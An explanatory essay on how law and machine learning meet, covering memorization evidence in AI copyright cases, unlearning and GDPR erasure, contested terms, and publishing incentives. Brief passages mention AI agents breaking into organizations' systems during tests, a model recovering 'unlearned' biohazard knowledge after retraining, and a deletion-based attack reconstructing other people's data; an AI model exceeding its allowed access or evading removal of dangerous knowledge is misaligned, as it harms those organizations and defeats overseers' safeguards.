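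3. The authors generated 100 answers for each passage and pooled the matches, which gave chance 100 opportunities.
4. They didn't run the procedure on books published after the models' training, so nobody knows what score it would give a book the models had never seen.
5. The resulting fragments are scattered and out of order, and putting them in order requires the book. Cooper estimates conservatively that the experiments on one of the models cost about $11,500, so this is no substitute for buying a copy.

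A calculation shows how the first and third problems combine. Suppose a model that has never seen a book has a 50% chance of correctly predicting each word of a very predictable phrase in it. The chance of getting five words in a row right is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, but over 100 independent answers, the chance of at least one match is about 96%. For a run of 37 equally predictable words, that chance is less than one in a billion.

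The paper's own results support the criticism. In 24 of its 243 pairings of a book and a model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, even though no single answer contained a match of more than 20 words with its passage. In a control experiment, GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after extra training on invented stories, and the paper described the extraction in that experiment as "near-zero." It can't then treat the same score in the main experiment as extraction of a fifth of the book.

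Cooper accepts part of the paper. Some of its matches run to hundreds of words, which chance can't explain, and extra training probably does reveal text that a model memorized earlier. But the other side's expert could easily challenge the 85–90% figure, and a lawyer who cited it could lose credibility for the sound evidence too.

Haviv and colleagues agree with Cooper that researchers should report what the tester already knew and put in the prompt, and that a high score does not establish infringement. They disagree about whether a well-supported finding of memorization is enough to call the model itself a copy.

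### Two rulings in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely ruled in its favor. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by chance. It found that the model's parameters embodied the lyrics, and that this was a reproduction under German law. The court's reasoning is very close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's.

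Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that the court held that simple prompts don't make users liable for ChatGPT's output, so OpenAI could not shift the blame to them. A user who asks for a song's lyrics contributes little beyond the request, although Haviv and colleagues emphasize the user's role.

On July 31, 2026, the same chamber of the court ruled against Suno, an American company whose AI generates music. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young," which Suno's model reproduced in response to relatively simple prompts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), published in a British journalists' union's The Freelance, reports that the court heard some of the academic research on extraction and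 compared the model to an MP3 file. An MP3 discards part of the original recording, but people can still play the song.

The judges ordered Suno to stop storing the six songs as parameters in its model, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*. That order is harder to obey than an order to delete a file, because no single weight holds a song. Suno could retrain the model without the songs. It could instead add a filter, but the model would still have the songs memorized, and the court might not accept that.

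The court also applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and rejected Suno's fair-use defense. Two American judges had ruled in 2025 that training a language model can be fair use. Ahmed and colleagues note that in both cases the judges observed that the authors who sued had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. The Munich court had such outputs as evidence. It also found that Suno had obtained the songs by getting around YouTube's download restrictions, so the outputs don't fully explain the different ruling, but the contrast suggests that evidence of memorization could change the result of an American case too.

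### Why London reached the opposite answer

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence the training took place in Britain, and it dropped its claims about training and outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Its main remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy."

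In November 2025, the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article can be intangible, so an AI model can be one. But according to the law firm CMS, she found that Stable Diffusion did not embody any infringing copies of Getty's works and rejected the claim.

| | GEMA v OpenAI | GEMA v Suno | Getty v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Court** | Munich, November 2025 | Munich, July 2026 | London, November 2025 |
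| **Works** | Lyrics of nine songs | Six songs | Getty's images |
| **Legal question about the model** | Is it a reproduction? | Is it a reproduction? | Is it an "infringing copy" that someone imported or dealt in? |
| **Outputs** | Closely matched the lyrics | Reproduced the songs | Getty dropped this claim |
| **Does the model contain copies?** | Yes | Yes | No |

The conflict comes partly from differences in the evidence. GEMA could show the judges outputs that matched specific songs. Getty's team got Stable Diffusion to reproduce Getty's trademark, but by imitating the exact wording and structure of Getty's own captions. A watermark that appears on many pictures is also weak evidence that the model has memorized any one of them.

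The courts also seem to disagree about what counts as storing a work. The Munich judges considered it enough that people could get the songs back out. The London judge looked for copies in the model and found none. An early version of Stable Diffusion reproduced the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz, so it had memorized at least one picture. This doesn't prove that it had memorized any of Getty's, and a court can decide only the case in front of it. The London ruling is therefore easier to defend as a finding about Getty's images than as a description of how image models work.

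None of the three rulings was final when last reported. OpenAI's case was under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). Suno still had time to appeal in early September. The same chamber issued both Munich decisions, so a higher court that rejected its reasoning in one case would probably undermine the other.

Getty was due before the Court of Appeal in the week of November 9, 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. But the appeal may not settle whether models contain copies, because Getty now argues that an "infringing copy" doesn't require anyone to have made an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). If the judges agree, Getty could win without proving memorization.

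The European Union's highest court may also rule on outputs. In November 2026, one of its advisers suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's responses infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court doesn't have to follow its adviser.

### What a measurement can decide

A good experiment can show that a particular model reproduces a particular passage, and how often it does so with given prompts and settings. With the right controls, it can rule out chance and show how much of the text the tester supplied. It can also show that a model has memorized one of an author's books and almost nothing of another. The collaboration between lawyers and computer scientists has clearly helped with questions like these, for which judges used to have to rely on competing metaphors.

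Failing to find memorized text in a model doesn't prove that the model memorized none, just as a safety audit that finds no problems doesn't prove that a system is safe. A company can show that several strong methods found no trace of a book, and a judge may reasonably accept that, but it is weaker evidence than a successful extraction.

Other questions have no experimental answer. If a passage appears once in 1,000 tries, a court still has to decide whether that is often enough to matter, whether the passage is protected expression, whether the company or the user is responsible for the copy, and whether the copying was fair. A German judge and an American judge could accept the same measurement and reach different results, because the two countries' laws set different tests.

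Courts could at least avoid later disputes about the measurement if the two sides' experts agreed on the method before anyone ran a test. The experts would choose the works, the prompts, the settings, the shortest match that counts, and a control book published after the model's training. The judge would then know how to interpret the score before learning which side it favored.

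## Do lawyers, policymakers and machine learning researchers mean the same things?

Lawyers and computer scientists know they disagree about whether a model that can reproduce a book is a "copy" of it. They may not notice when they use words like "deletion," "audit" and "bias" differently, and a company's engineers can then break a rule while doing what they think it requires.

### Artificial intelligence

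In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), Krafft, Young and colleagues compared researchers' definitions of AI with those in policy documents. They surveyed AI researchers twice, mostly through mailing lists, with 98 people in the first sample and 86 in the second, and read 40 policy documents from governments, companies and nonprofits. They sorted the definitions into those that compare machines with humans and those that describe systems that reason correctly or achieve set goals.

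Of the 18 researchers who wrote their own definition, 72% favored the second kind, as did 65% of those who chose from a list in the second survey. The first sample is small, but the second survey's results were similar. In the policy documents, 57% of the definitions compared machines with humans. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. Some of the documents came from companies such as Microsoft, so the set is an imperfect guide to what officials think.

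The gap matters when a city has to decide which of its systems a new law covers. In the first survey, 80% of researchers agreed that automated license plate readers use AI. Earlier research on Seattle found that government employees didn't think of the readers, or of software that compares booking photos, as AI. If Seattle passed a law requiring departments to report their AI systems, the police might omit both in good faith.

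Krafft and colleagues also worried that defining AI by its similarity to humans would draw attention to hypothetical machines. That argument is weaker now that AI systems do much of what such definitions describe, but the definitions could still exclude a license plate reader.

### Bias, audits and open source

In machine learning, "bias" often means a measurable difference between groups, such as a higher error rate for women. In law, such a difference is not enough to prove discrimination, and neither is failing to meet the 80% guideline for hiring. If a hiring model scores one group too low, an engineer might give that group a lower cutoff. But the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests, so this correction would be illegal if a court treated the model's score as such a test.

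Machine learning researchers use "audit" for many kinds of outside test, though the word suggests an accountant checking a company's books against a standard. New York City requires a "bias audit" of some hiring software, in which an independent auditor compares selection rates across groups. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and still comply, but a job applicant who hears that the software was audited may assume that it passed.

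"Red-teaming" means attacking a system to find its flaws, and it is most informative when the attack succeeds. If a law requires red-teaming but doesn't specify how much effort it takes or what must happen afterward, it requires only an attempt.

Software developers use "open source" for programs that anyone may use, study, change and share. AI companies often apply it to any model whose weights people can download. Meta has called its Llama models open source, although the Llama 3.1 license requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but under the European Commission's guidelines, a model does not qualify if its license limits the number of users. A developer that relied on the industry's meaning could therefore fail to produce documents that the Act requires.

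### Model and system

The difference between a model and the system built around it can determine who has to answer a complaint. Suppose a chatbot gives out a man's old address. The address may be in the model's weights, or the chatbot may have found it by searching the web or a collection of company files.

France's data protection authority, CNIL, warns in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) that people can easily blame the model by mistake. If another company added the files, the man has to send his request to that company. Even if the model's developer retrained the model at great expense, the chatbot would still give out the address.

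### Four ways to delete someone's data

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have organizations erase their personal data. For a database, this means finding a record and deleting it. "Machine unlearning" tries to do something similar for a trained model. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) presents it as a way for providers to comply with legal requests without retraining from scratch.

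Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that the term "machine unlearning" now covers two different goals, removing the influence of particular data from a model and suppressing particular content in its outputs. The paper is joint work between law professors, such as Grimmelmann and Lemley, and machine learning researchers from universities and companies.

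Suppose a woman finds that a chatbot can recite her phone number and describe an illness she once discussed on a web forum. She asks the developer to erase her data. The developer has four main options.

| What the developer does | What it changes | What may remain | How it meets the legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes her posts from the training data | The dataset | Whatever the current model learned from them | Covers the dataset, but not the model |
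| Retrains the model without them | The model | Other copies of her data, and the model's ability to guess | Strongest response, but the law may not require it if the cost is disproportionate |
| Uses approximate unlearning | Some of the model's weights | Traces of her data | Unsettled |
| Blocks outputs about her | The system around the model | Her data, in both the dataset and the model | CNIL accepts it as a fallback if it works well enough |

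**Deleting the training data** is the easiest, because a dataset works much like a database, but the developer still has to find the data of the person who made the request. If the developer can't identify her posts, CNIL says it may tell her so and let her supply more information, such as a username. With photographs, somebody also has to decide whether her request covers family pictures or ones in which she is only in the background. CNIL also recommends telling her whether the developer has applied her request to the dataset or to the model, since she will probably assume both.

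**Retraining** removes the influence of her posts if the developer finds them all. Under the GDPR, the developer normally has a month to respond, or up to three months for complex requests. At the earlier assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, retraining Llama 3.1 405B every three months would cost about $250 million a year. CNIL lets developers take such costs into account. In one of its examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that correctly describes public figures' roles, and the developer may in principle refuse. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim, and the developer has to offer a solution.

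Even a retrained model might produce the woman's phone number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. It might also guess her illness if a user supplies her age and address and the model has learned about similar people. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw something very like him, because the training data included people's own photographs of the character.

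**Approximate unlearning** changes the existing model so that it resembles one trained without her data. Some methods have mathematical proofs, but the proofs are probabilistic and depend on assumptions that may not hold in practice. Researchers designed most of these methods for simpler models that sort things into categories. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that existing methods are inconsistent with the field's original definition of unlearning.

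A related technique edits particular facts in a model, but it can work inconsistently. Nolte, Finck and Meding tried it for *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data* (2025), editing a small language model to change its answer about the US president's name. The model gave the new answer to their test question but the old one to a related question, so a company that checked only the first question would have reported success.

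**Blocking outputs** leaves the data in the model. To block one person's phone number specifically, the developer has to keep a record of it. CNIL prefers general filters for personal data over a list of people who have objected, partly because gaps in the outputs could help an attacker work out who is on the list. Filters also don't protect people if the model's weights are public.

### Does hiding the data count as erasing it?

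European law gives some support to blocking. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from its search results in member states, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information.

A more recent case suggests a limit on what counts as erasure. A man wanted the Diocese of Ghent to erase his baptism data, and the diocese relied on striking out the entry. In October 2026 an adviser to the same EU court concluded that a struck-through entry people can still read is not erased, as Rijo (2026) reported in *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase a man's baptism data*. The opinion isn't a judgment and doesn't concern AI. If the court agrees, though, an AI filter that people can get around would be harder to defend as erasure than one they can't, because they could still read the data.

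Computer scientists may not see a problem here. *Memory Undone* (2026), a paper on forgetting in data systems, defines erasure as either removing data or disabling access to it.

Regulators also disagree about whether a model contains personal data. The authorities in Hamburg and Denmark have argued that training turns personal data into abstract numbers, so a language model doesn't contain any. On that view, the woman's right covers the dataset and perhaps the outputs, but not the weights. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national authorities, says developers can't assume a model is anonymous.

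Nolte and colleagues go further, arguing that a model is personal data if someone could extract information about an identifiable person from it by reasonable means. Downloading or sharing such a model would then count as processing personal data, and a university group that did so might owe legal duties to people it didn't know about. Their test is sensible because it depends on what people can get out of the model, but it would require many small groups to investigate models they didn't build.

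### How deletion can expose other people

Bogen and colleagues showed that retraining may not protect the person who asks for deletion. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) showed that retraining can also harm people who did not request deletion.

A simple example uses a median, the middle value in a list. Suppose a website publishes the median of five salaries: $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000. It shows $50,000. The best-paid person then asks the website to delete their salary. Four salaries remain, and if the website uses the lower of the two middle values, it now shows $40,000, which is another person's salary.

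A median always reveals somebody's value, so Cohen and colleagues also describe a statistic that is safe to publish once if a little random noise is added. It counts the items whose number of copies leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. An attacker contributes three copies of an item and later deletes two. The item is then counted if the other people's data includes it once, because two copies remain, but not if their data doesn't include it, because only one remains. Noise can hide a single answer, but an attacker who repeats this with many combinations of items can reconstruct almost all of the other people's data, unless the noise is very large.

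They prove that, for another specially designed task, an attacker who controls only a few records can do the same. The proofs concern artificial statistics rather than attacks on a chatbot, and the attacker has to see a fresh result after each round of deletions. Even so, the proofs undermine the idea that perfect retraining guarantees privacy. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) explains that this is because retraining determines what the outputs are, while privacy depends on what they reveal.

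The woman also can't easily check what the developer did. The developer can compare the original model with the altered one, while she can only query the version now in use. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) treats the developer's comparison and an outsider's attempt to infer something from the deployed model as separate tests. A regulator would have to decide which one counts as proof of deletion.

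The term "unlearning" has since spread from privacy to safety, where it fits even less well. A developer can remove a file, but no single file holds the knowledge of how to make a toxic molecule, and much of that knowledge follows from ordinary high school chemistry. Bogen and colleagues cite research in which a model that had "unlearned" information about biological hazards recovered it after further training on harmless, unrelated text.

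### Can a law control AI through written prompts?

A system prompt is a set of written instructions that a company gives a model before any user types a question, such as "avoid generating content about real public figures." Lawyers can read one easily, so it looks to them like a rule they could inspect or amend. A machine learning researcher sees it as another input that makes some outputs more likely.

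Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) examined this difference in *Prompt Governance?*, a paper for FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They searched a research database for work from 2022 to 2025, narrowed 923 records to 287 papers, and extracted each paper's claims about what system prompts can do. They grouped the claims under eight goals and noted whether each was favorable or critical. They also studied President Trump's order on "woke AI" in the federal government and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both of which treat system prompts as something officials can govern.

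The papers disagree about prompts that state explicit values. Some report that these prompts make unsafe answers less frequent. Others find that models follow the values their developers trained into them more reliably than values added in a prompt. Prompts written by software can look nothing like what a person would write, so reading one may reveal little about its effect. A chatbot may also be following instructions from the model's developer, the company that built the app and the user, and each of them may see only some of those instructions.

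Neumann and colleagues conclude that policies based on prompts can create a false sense of control. Their review collects other researchers' claims instead of testing models, some of them about models now several years old. Newer models may follow instructions better. The criticism can apply even if prompts are useful, because an agency that receives a system prompt learns what the company wanted the system to do but still has to test what it does.

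### What 18 state reports left undefined

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider gap between officials and researchers in *Regulating AI*. They found that 31 US states had set up committees on AI and that 18 of these had published reports. They compared the risks in those reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalog of more than 700 risks from 65 documents. They used the catalog to represent research on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use and are affected by computers.

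| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |

The comparison is rough. The catalog covers AI risk in general, and its compilers chose documents that classify risks, so those documents mention more risks. A single state report changes a percentage by almost six points. The researchers used a loose statistical cutoff across 24 kinds of risk, so a couple of the differences could be due to chance. The difference in the first row is still hard to dismiss, and it looks worse now that AI agents have broken into real organizations' systems during tests.

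These figures measure priorities more than how people define their terms. The evidence on definitions comes from the researchers' reading of the recommendations, which often used terms such as "high-risk," "misuse" and "transparency" without explaining how anyone would apply them. Some reports never defined AI. One recommendation was only to enact legal protections against its misuse, which is too vague for a legislator to turn into a law. Colorado's committee recognized the problem and called for a more specific definition of "consequential" decisions under the state's law.

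The committees' reports often traced unequal performance to biased training data and proposed risk assessments. Migineishvili and colleagues object that this treats bias as a fault in the model, when it may come from the policing or housing system that produced the data. The committees used "bias" in the engineer's sense, which will not help a tenant whose complaint is about the landlord's policy.

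### Shared definitions or useful vagueness

One remedy is to agree on definitions. Krafft and colleagues want a definition of AI that covers systems already in use, that non-experts can understand and that an agency can apply. They recommend the 2019 definition from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. It covers machine-based systems, such as license plate readers, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set.

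Regulators have begun to write shared definitions. Ireland's Data Protection Commission put a three-page glossary near the front of *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI. The European Commission's rules for counting training compute are more detailed, but they contain an error, which shows that a shared definition still needs checking by people who use it.

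Others think some vagueness is useful. The lack of a precise definition has probably helped AI research grow, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a 2016 report from Stanford. People who would never agree on what intelligence is could still share a department and a conference. Vague words can help committees in the same way, but they also have drawbacks. The UN panel's definition of AI, for example, omits the people who build the systems.

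Vagueness also lets old laws cover new technology. The GDPR doesn't say how to erase data from a language model, and a list of approved methods from 2016 would be useless now. CNIL can therefore tell developers that if unlearning improves, they may have to grant requests they can currently refuse. Bogen and colleagues similarly want judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts. But a developer choosing between a filter and a $62 million training run can't be sure which one a court will expect.

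Neither side has much evidence. In the state reports, vague terms appear alongside weak recommendations, but committees may have chosen vague terms because they couldn't agree on a policy. The Stanford report's remark is about a research field, where people aren't fined for misunderstanding a word. None of these sources tests whether a glossary changes what officials or engineers do.

In the survey by Krafft and colleagues, large majorities of researchers agreed on whether five of six technologies, from Siri to binoculars, were AI, even though they were given no definition. They split only over the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60% called AI. But when two members of the study team sorted the 18 written definitions into four types, they initially agreed on only 56% of them. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but people may find it easier to agree on examples than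 on abstract wording. If so, a list of worked cases, like CNIL's public figure and insurance customer, could help more than a glossary.

Researchers could test this inexpensively by giving lawyers, officials and engineers the same 20 deletion requests and counting how often they agree on what the developer must do. Some participants would get a glossary and others worked cases. Meanwhile, a legislature can specify what developers must do while leaving some flexibility in how much effort is required. It could require them to remove a person's data from future training sets, take reasonable steps to keep it out of current outputs, and tell the person which of the four things they have done.

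## Do publication, authorship and career rules reward joint work?

A lawyer and a machine learning researcher who ran that test would have to decide where to publish the results. The lawyer's colleagues would look for a law review article and the researcher's for a conference paper, while an official would prefer two pages before the next vote. They could write all three, but each employer would probably give full credit for only one.

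### Three ways to publish the same finding

| Route | Who decides | Usual form | Time | Counts most in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Law review** | Law students, mostly | Long article, one or two authors | Weeks for an offer, then months of editing | Law schools |
| **Machine learning conference** | Anonymous peer reviewers | About eight pages plus appendices, often many authors | About three months from a fixed deadline | Computer science departments |
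| **Policy report** | The center that publishes it | Anything from two pages to a book | Days to months | Policy schools, think tanks and government |

A law professor sends a finished article to many law reviews at once. The student editors can usually see who wrote it, and an author with one offer can use it to press a more prestigious journal for a quick decision. The editors then check every footnote. Law schools weigh these articles and the journals' prestige heavily in hiring and tenure, although few of the editors are experts in the subjects they cover.

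Machine learning researchers submit each paper to one conference at a time, and the reviewers don't see their names. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 had 17,886 reviewers for 24,661 papers and accepted 26.6% of them. Submissions were due by January 28, and authors learned the result on April 30. Computer science conferences publish full papers and often rank with journals or above them, so a hiring committee will look there first. The first author usually gets most of the credit.

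A policy center can publish a report as soon as its own staff are satisfied with it, perhaps within days of a new bill. A policy school may treat a report that changed a law as a major achievement, but a computer science department is more likely to count it as service, which rarely decides a tenure case.

Conferences also generally refuse work already published or submitted elsewhere, so a joint paper usually becomes either a law review article or a conference paper, and one author benefits less. A policy brief is easier to combine with another format. For example, Guha and colleagues' research on the four common proposals for regulating AI appeared as a Stanford policy brief in 2023 and as a law review article in 2024.

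Research suggests that interdisciplinary work has drawbacks for scientists' careers. *Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2017) studied almost 900 scientists and their 32,000 articles, and found that those who did interdisciplinary work were cited more but published fewer papers. A researcher with about six years to earn tenure will have fewer papers to show before the extra citations arrive. Funding may also be harder to get. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) examined 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council and found that the more interdisciplinary ones were less likely to succeed. Neither study was about law and machine learning in particular, and the second can't rule out that some of the interdisciplinary proposals were weaker.

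### A computer scientist in a law review

*The Files Are in the Computer*, the essay on memorization, appeared in the *Chicago-Kent Law Review* in 2025, in the journal's hundredth volume. Cooper and Grimmelmann presented an early version of their argument at an online symposium hosted by the journal in April 2024, four months after the New York Times sued OpenAI, and released a new draft by July.

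The symposium gave the essay a deadline and a journal, so the authors didn't have to go through a round of competing offers. A draft was public before the printed version came out, so lawyers in the pending cases could read the argument while it was still useful to them. Neither the symposium nor the draft provided a review of the technical definitions by machine learning reviewers, as a conference would have.

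The law review article probably earned Grimmelmann more professional credit than Cooper. Grimmelmann was already a law professor, and law professors normally publish in law reviews. Cooper had just finished a doctorate in computer science, and a hiring committee in that field would have had little idea how to rank a law review. Such a committee can judge Cooper's technical papers on extraction much more easily. A junior researcher who wants to write for lawyers may therefore need two publication records, one for each audience.

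### A catalog with 33 authors

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* faced different difficulties because it was too long for a conference, reported no new experiment, and had two lead authors and 31 others. Reuel and colleagues posted it in July 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) nine months later. They used several methods that other large teams could copy.

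"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" includes a note saying that its two lead authors contributed equally and are listed in random order. Without the note, a committee would assume that Reuel, listed first, had done more than Bucknall. A short citation would still drop Bucknall's name, so the requested citation is "Reuel, Bucknall, et al.", though people don't always follow such requests.

Under the same note, authorship implies endorsement of the whole paper only for the two lead authors. This let people from universities, think tanks and companies contribute what they knew without committing themselves, or seeming to commit their employers, to all 101 research questions. Officials therefore shouldn't take the list of 33 authors as a sign that all of them agree with everything in the paper. A hiring committee still can't tell from the author order what the people in the middle of the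 list contributed.

The two-page policy brief at the end of the paper gives officials a version they might read. Because the brief is part of a peer-reviewed publication, a computer science department can also count it without having to decide how much credit a brief deserves on its own.

Publishing in TMLR solved the remaining problem. Bommasani points out that the NeurIPS call for papers doesn't mention surveys, whereas TMLR invites them and gives awards for outstanding ones. TMLR also accepts papers throughout the year. Journal papers in this field usually get less notice than conference papers, but conferences have begun to include some of them. NeurIPS (2026) announced that 88 journal papers, 64 of them from TMLR, would get a place at that year's conference.

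### Conference tracks for arguments

Machine learning conferences accommodate policy arguments mainly through position papers. ICML lists regulation among the suitable topics and tells reviewers that they needn't agree with a paper to accept it. The title must state the position. Authors must answer credible opposing views in a separate section, and they should say who ought to do what next. A lawyer would find most of this familiar except the length limit, which was eight pages for the main text in ICML's 2025 instructions.

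Some position papers combine law and machine learning even though one person wrote them. ICML (2026) lists one by Nikita Marshalkin on whether software that estimates a person's age from a photograph processes biometric data. If it does, that can trigger consent rules in Europe and damages in Illinois. Marshalkin tested 14 models on three face-verification benchmarks and found that the age estimators fell far short of being able to identify anyone. Law review editors would have had trouble checking the experiment, and reviewers for a conference's main track might not have seen why it mattered.

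Position paper tracks are still small. Kim and colleagues count 743 position papers among the ICML 2026 submissions, or 3%, and 23,918 main-track papers. The 26.6% acceptance rate covers both tracks, so it is a poor guide to a position paper's chances. The 2025 program had 73 position papers and 3,260 main-track papers, according to ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

NeurIPS opened its own position paper track in 2025. It received nearly 700 submissions, considered 496 after withdrawals and early rejections, and accepted 40, or about 8% of those considered (NeurIPS, 2025). The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, or 24.5%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The chairs wanted to give a few position papers a lot of attention, but they acknowledged complaints that so small a selection left out too many viewpoints.

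The review process also went badly. NeurIPS (2026) later disclosed that about 35% of the reviewers didn't respond. Decisions came so late that some authors missed the deadlines for submitting elsewhere, which can set someone on the job market back a year. Many people also thought the track was biased against technical topics, even though it was supposed to bring policy and technical authors together. For 2026 the chairs promised a timetable and acceptance standards closer to those of the other tracks, along with a shared pool of reviewers.

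NeurIPS (2026) required authors to write their position papers substantially themselves, and used the AI-text detector Pangram to check. Of 969 submissions, the chairs rejected 178 without review. For another 123, they asked for evidence, such as earlier drafts, that people had done the thinking. Pangram flagged at least half of the text as AI-generated in 70.5% of the submissions, compared with 1% of the papers accepted at FAccT in 2025. This comparison overstates the difference, because the FAccT papers were a year older and had already passed review. Still, a legal scholar who submits to the track now competes with a great deal of machine-written argument, and may need saved drafts to show that the work is their own.

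### Workshops that let authors publish twice

A non-archival workshop reviews a paper and gives it an audience but doesn't count as its publication, so the authors can still send it to a law review or a conference. The EurIPS Workshop on Private AI Governance (2025) in Copenhagen even welcomed papers already published elsewhere. It took submissions as short as two pages and promised decisions two weeks after the deadline. RegML's *Call for Papers* (2025), for a NeurIPS workshop on regulation and machine learning, allowed 24 days for review and hid the authors' names from reviewers.

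These workshops are probably the easiest place for the two fields to meet, but they help careers least, since committees in both fields tend to ignore them. Places are also limited. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) reports that ICML accepted 44 workshops for 2026, on topics from theory to social questions.

As a compromise, FAccT has let authors publish only an abstract of an accepted paper in its proceedings, which keeps the full text free for a journal. The Association for Computing Machinery, which sponsors FAccT, also runs a Symposium on Computer Science and Law for people from both professions. Both venues provide full peer review by people who expect mixed methods. But FAccT is small compared with NeurIPS, with a little over 200 papers in the chairs' 2025 comparison, and the law symposium is even more specialized. A committee outside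 the area may not know what acceptance at either one means.

### What arXiv stopped accepting

Most AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free website, before peer review. In *Attention Authors* (October 31, 2025), arXiv announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. It added that workshop review would generally not be enough.

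AI had made such papers very easy to produce. arXiv complained that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies," 404 Media reported. According to The Decoder, arXiv said the rule wasn't new, because it had never officially accepted such papers and moderators had let them in only at their discretion. The rule doesn't affect ordinary research papers on the social effects of technology.

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimated who would lose most from restrictions on reviews, surveys and position papers. They used a language model to identify these types of paper among about 138,000 computer science papers, based on titles and abstracts. The restricted types made up 49.2% of papers in the "Computers and Society" category, where much policy writing appears, compared with 5.7% in machine learning and 2.4% in computer vision. They made up 59.7% of papers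 on a topic labeled "safety research."

These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Some of the papers had passed peer review or would pass it later, so the rule would delay them but not keep them out. The sorting also followed a typical computer scientist's idea of a review paper, which may not suit a legal argument that includes some data. But arXiv's moderators may well share that idea, and they also start from the title and abstract.

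Elazar and Antoniak also question whether the rule addresses the problem. They found signs of AI writing in 43.3% of the restricted papers from 2025 and in 23.3% of the others. But the others are so much more numerous that they included an estimated 26,801 AI-written papers, against 4,783 in the restricted group. arXiv could reply that a bad survey wastes more of a moderator's time than a bad experiment, or is less useful if it is posted, but it published no data on either.

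For policy writing, the main problem is delay. A legislature or agency may want comments within 60 days, and an ICML decision took 92 days. If a paper has a 27% chance of acceptance at each conference, independent of earlier results, it has a 47% chance of being accepted within two attempts, which would take most of a year. If a moderator had taken the open-problems paper for a survey, arXiv would not have posted it until TMLR accepted it, nine months after the authors actually posted it.

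Authors can post elsewhere. Legal scholars already use SSRN, and the Stanford Digital Repository has offered Stanford authors a permanent identifier for papers that arXiv now refuses. But fewer machine learning researchers look in those places, so the rule takes away some readers. It also takes away some credit, because getting a complete paper onto arXiv can itself confer status in machine learning, according to a scholar quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

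A subtler objection comes from *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), which models what happens when people use AI to summarize a whole field. Suppose AI gives the wrong answer to some question and a share *s* of papers repeat it. Careful authors get the right answer with probability *q*, and reviewers accept a paper that contradicts the AI with probability *r*. A summary that follows the majority will be right only if

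*s* < 1 − 1 / (*q*(1 + *r*)).

If careful authors are right 80% of the time and a website posts everything (*r* = 1), the summary stays correct until 37.5% of papers repeat the mistake. If reviewers rely on the same AI and reject half of the papers that contradict the mistake, the limit drops to about 17%. On this argument, arXiv made itself dependent on a review process that AI may already have distorted.

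The model depends on its assumption that reviewers defer to AI, and Kim and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it. They ran an experiment at ICML in which randomly chosen papers had reviewers who could not use AI, while reviewers of the rest could be allowed limited help. The conference accepted 27.0% of the first group and 26.5% of the second. However, 22.5% of the reviewers under a ban admitted in a survey that they had used AI anyway, and the experiment didn't look separately at papers that contradicted what an AI would say.

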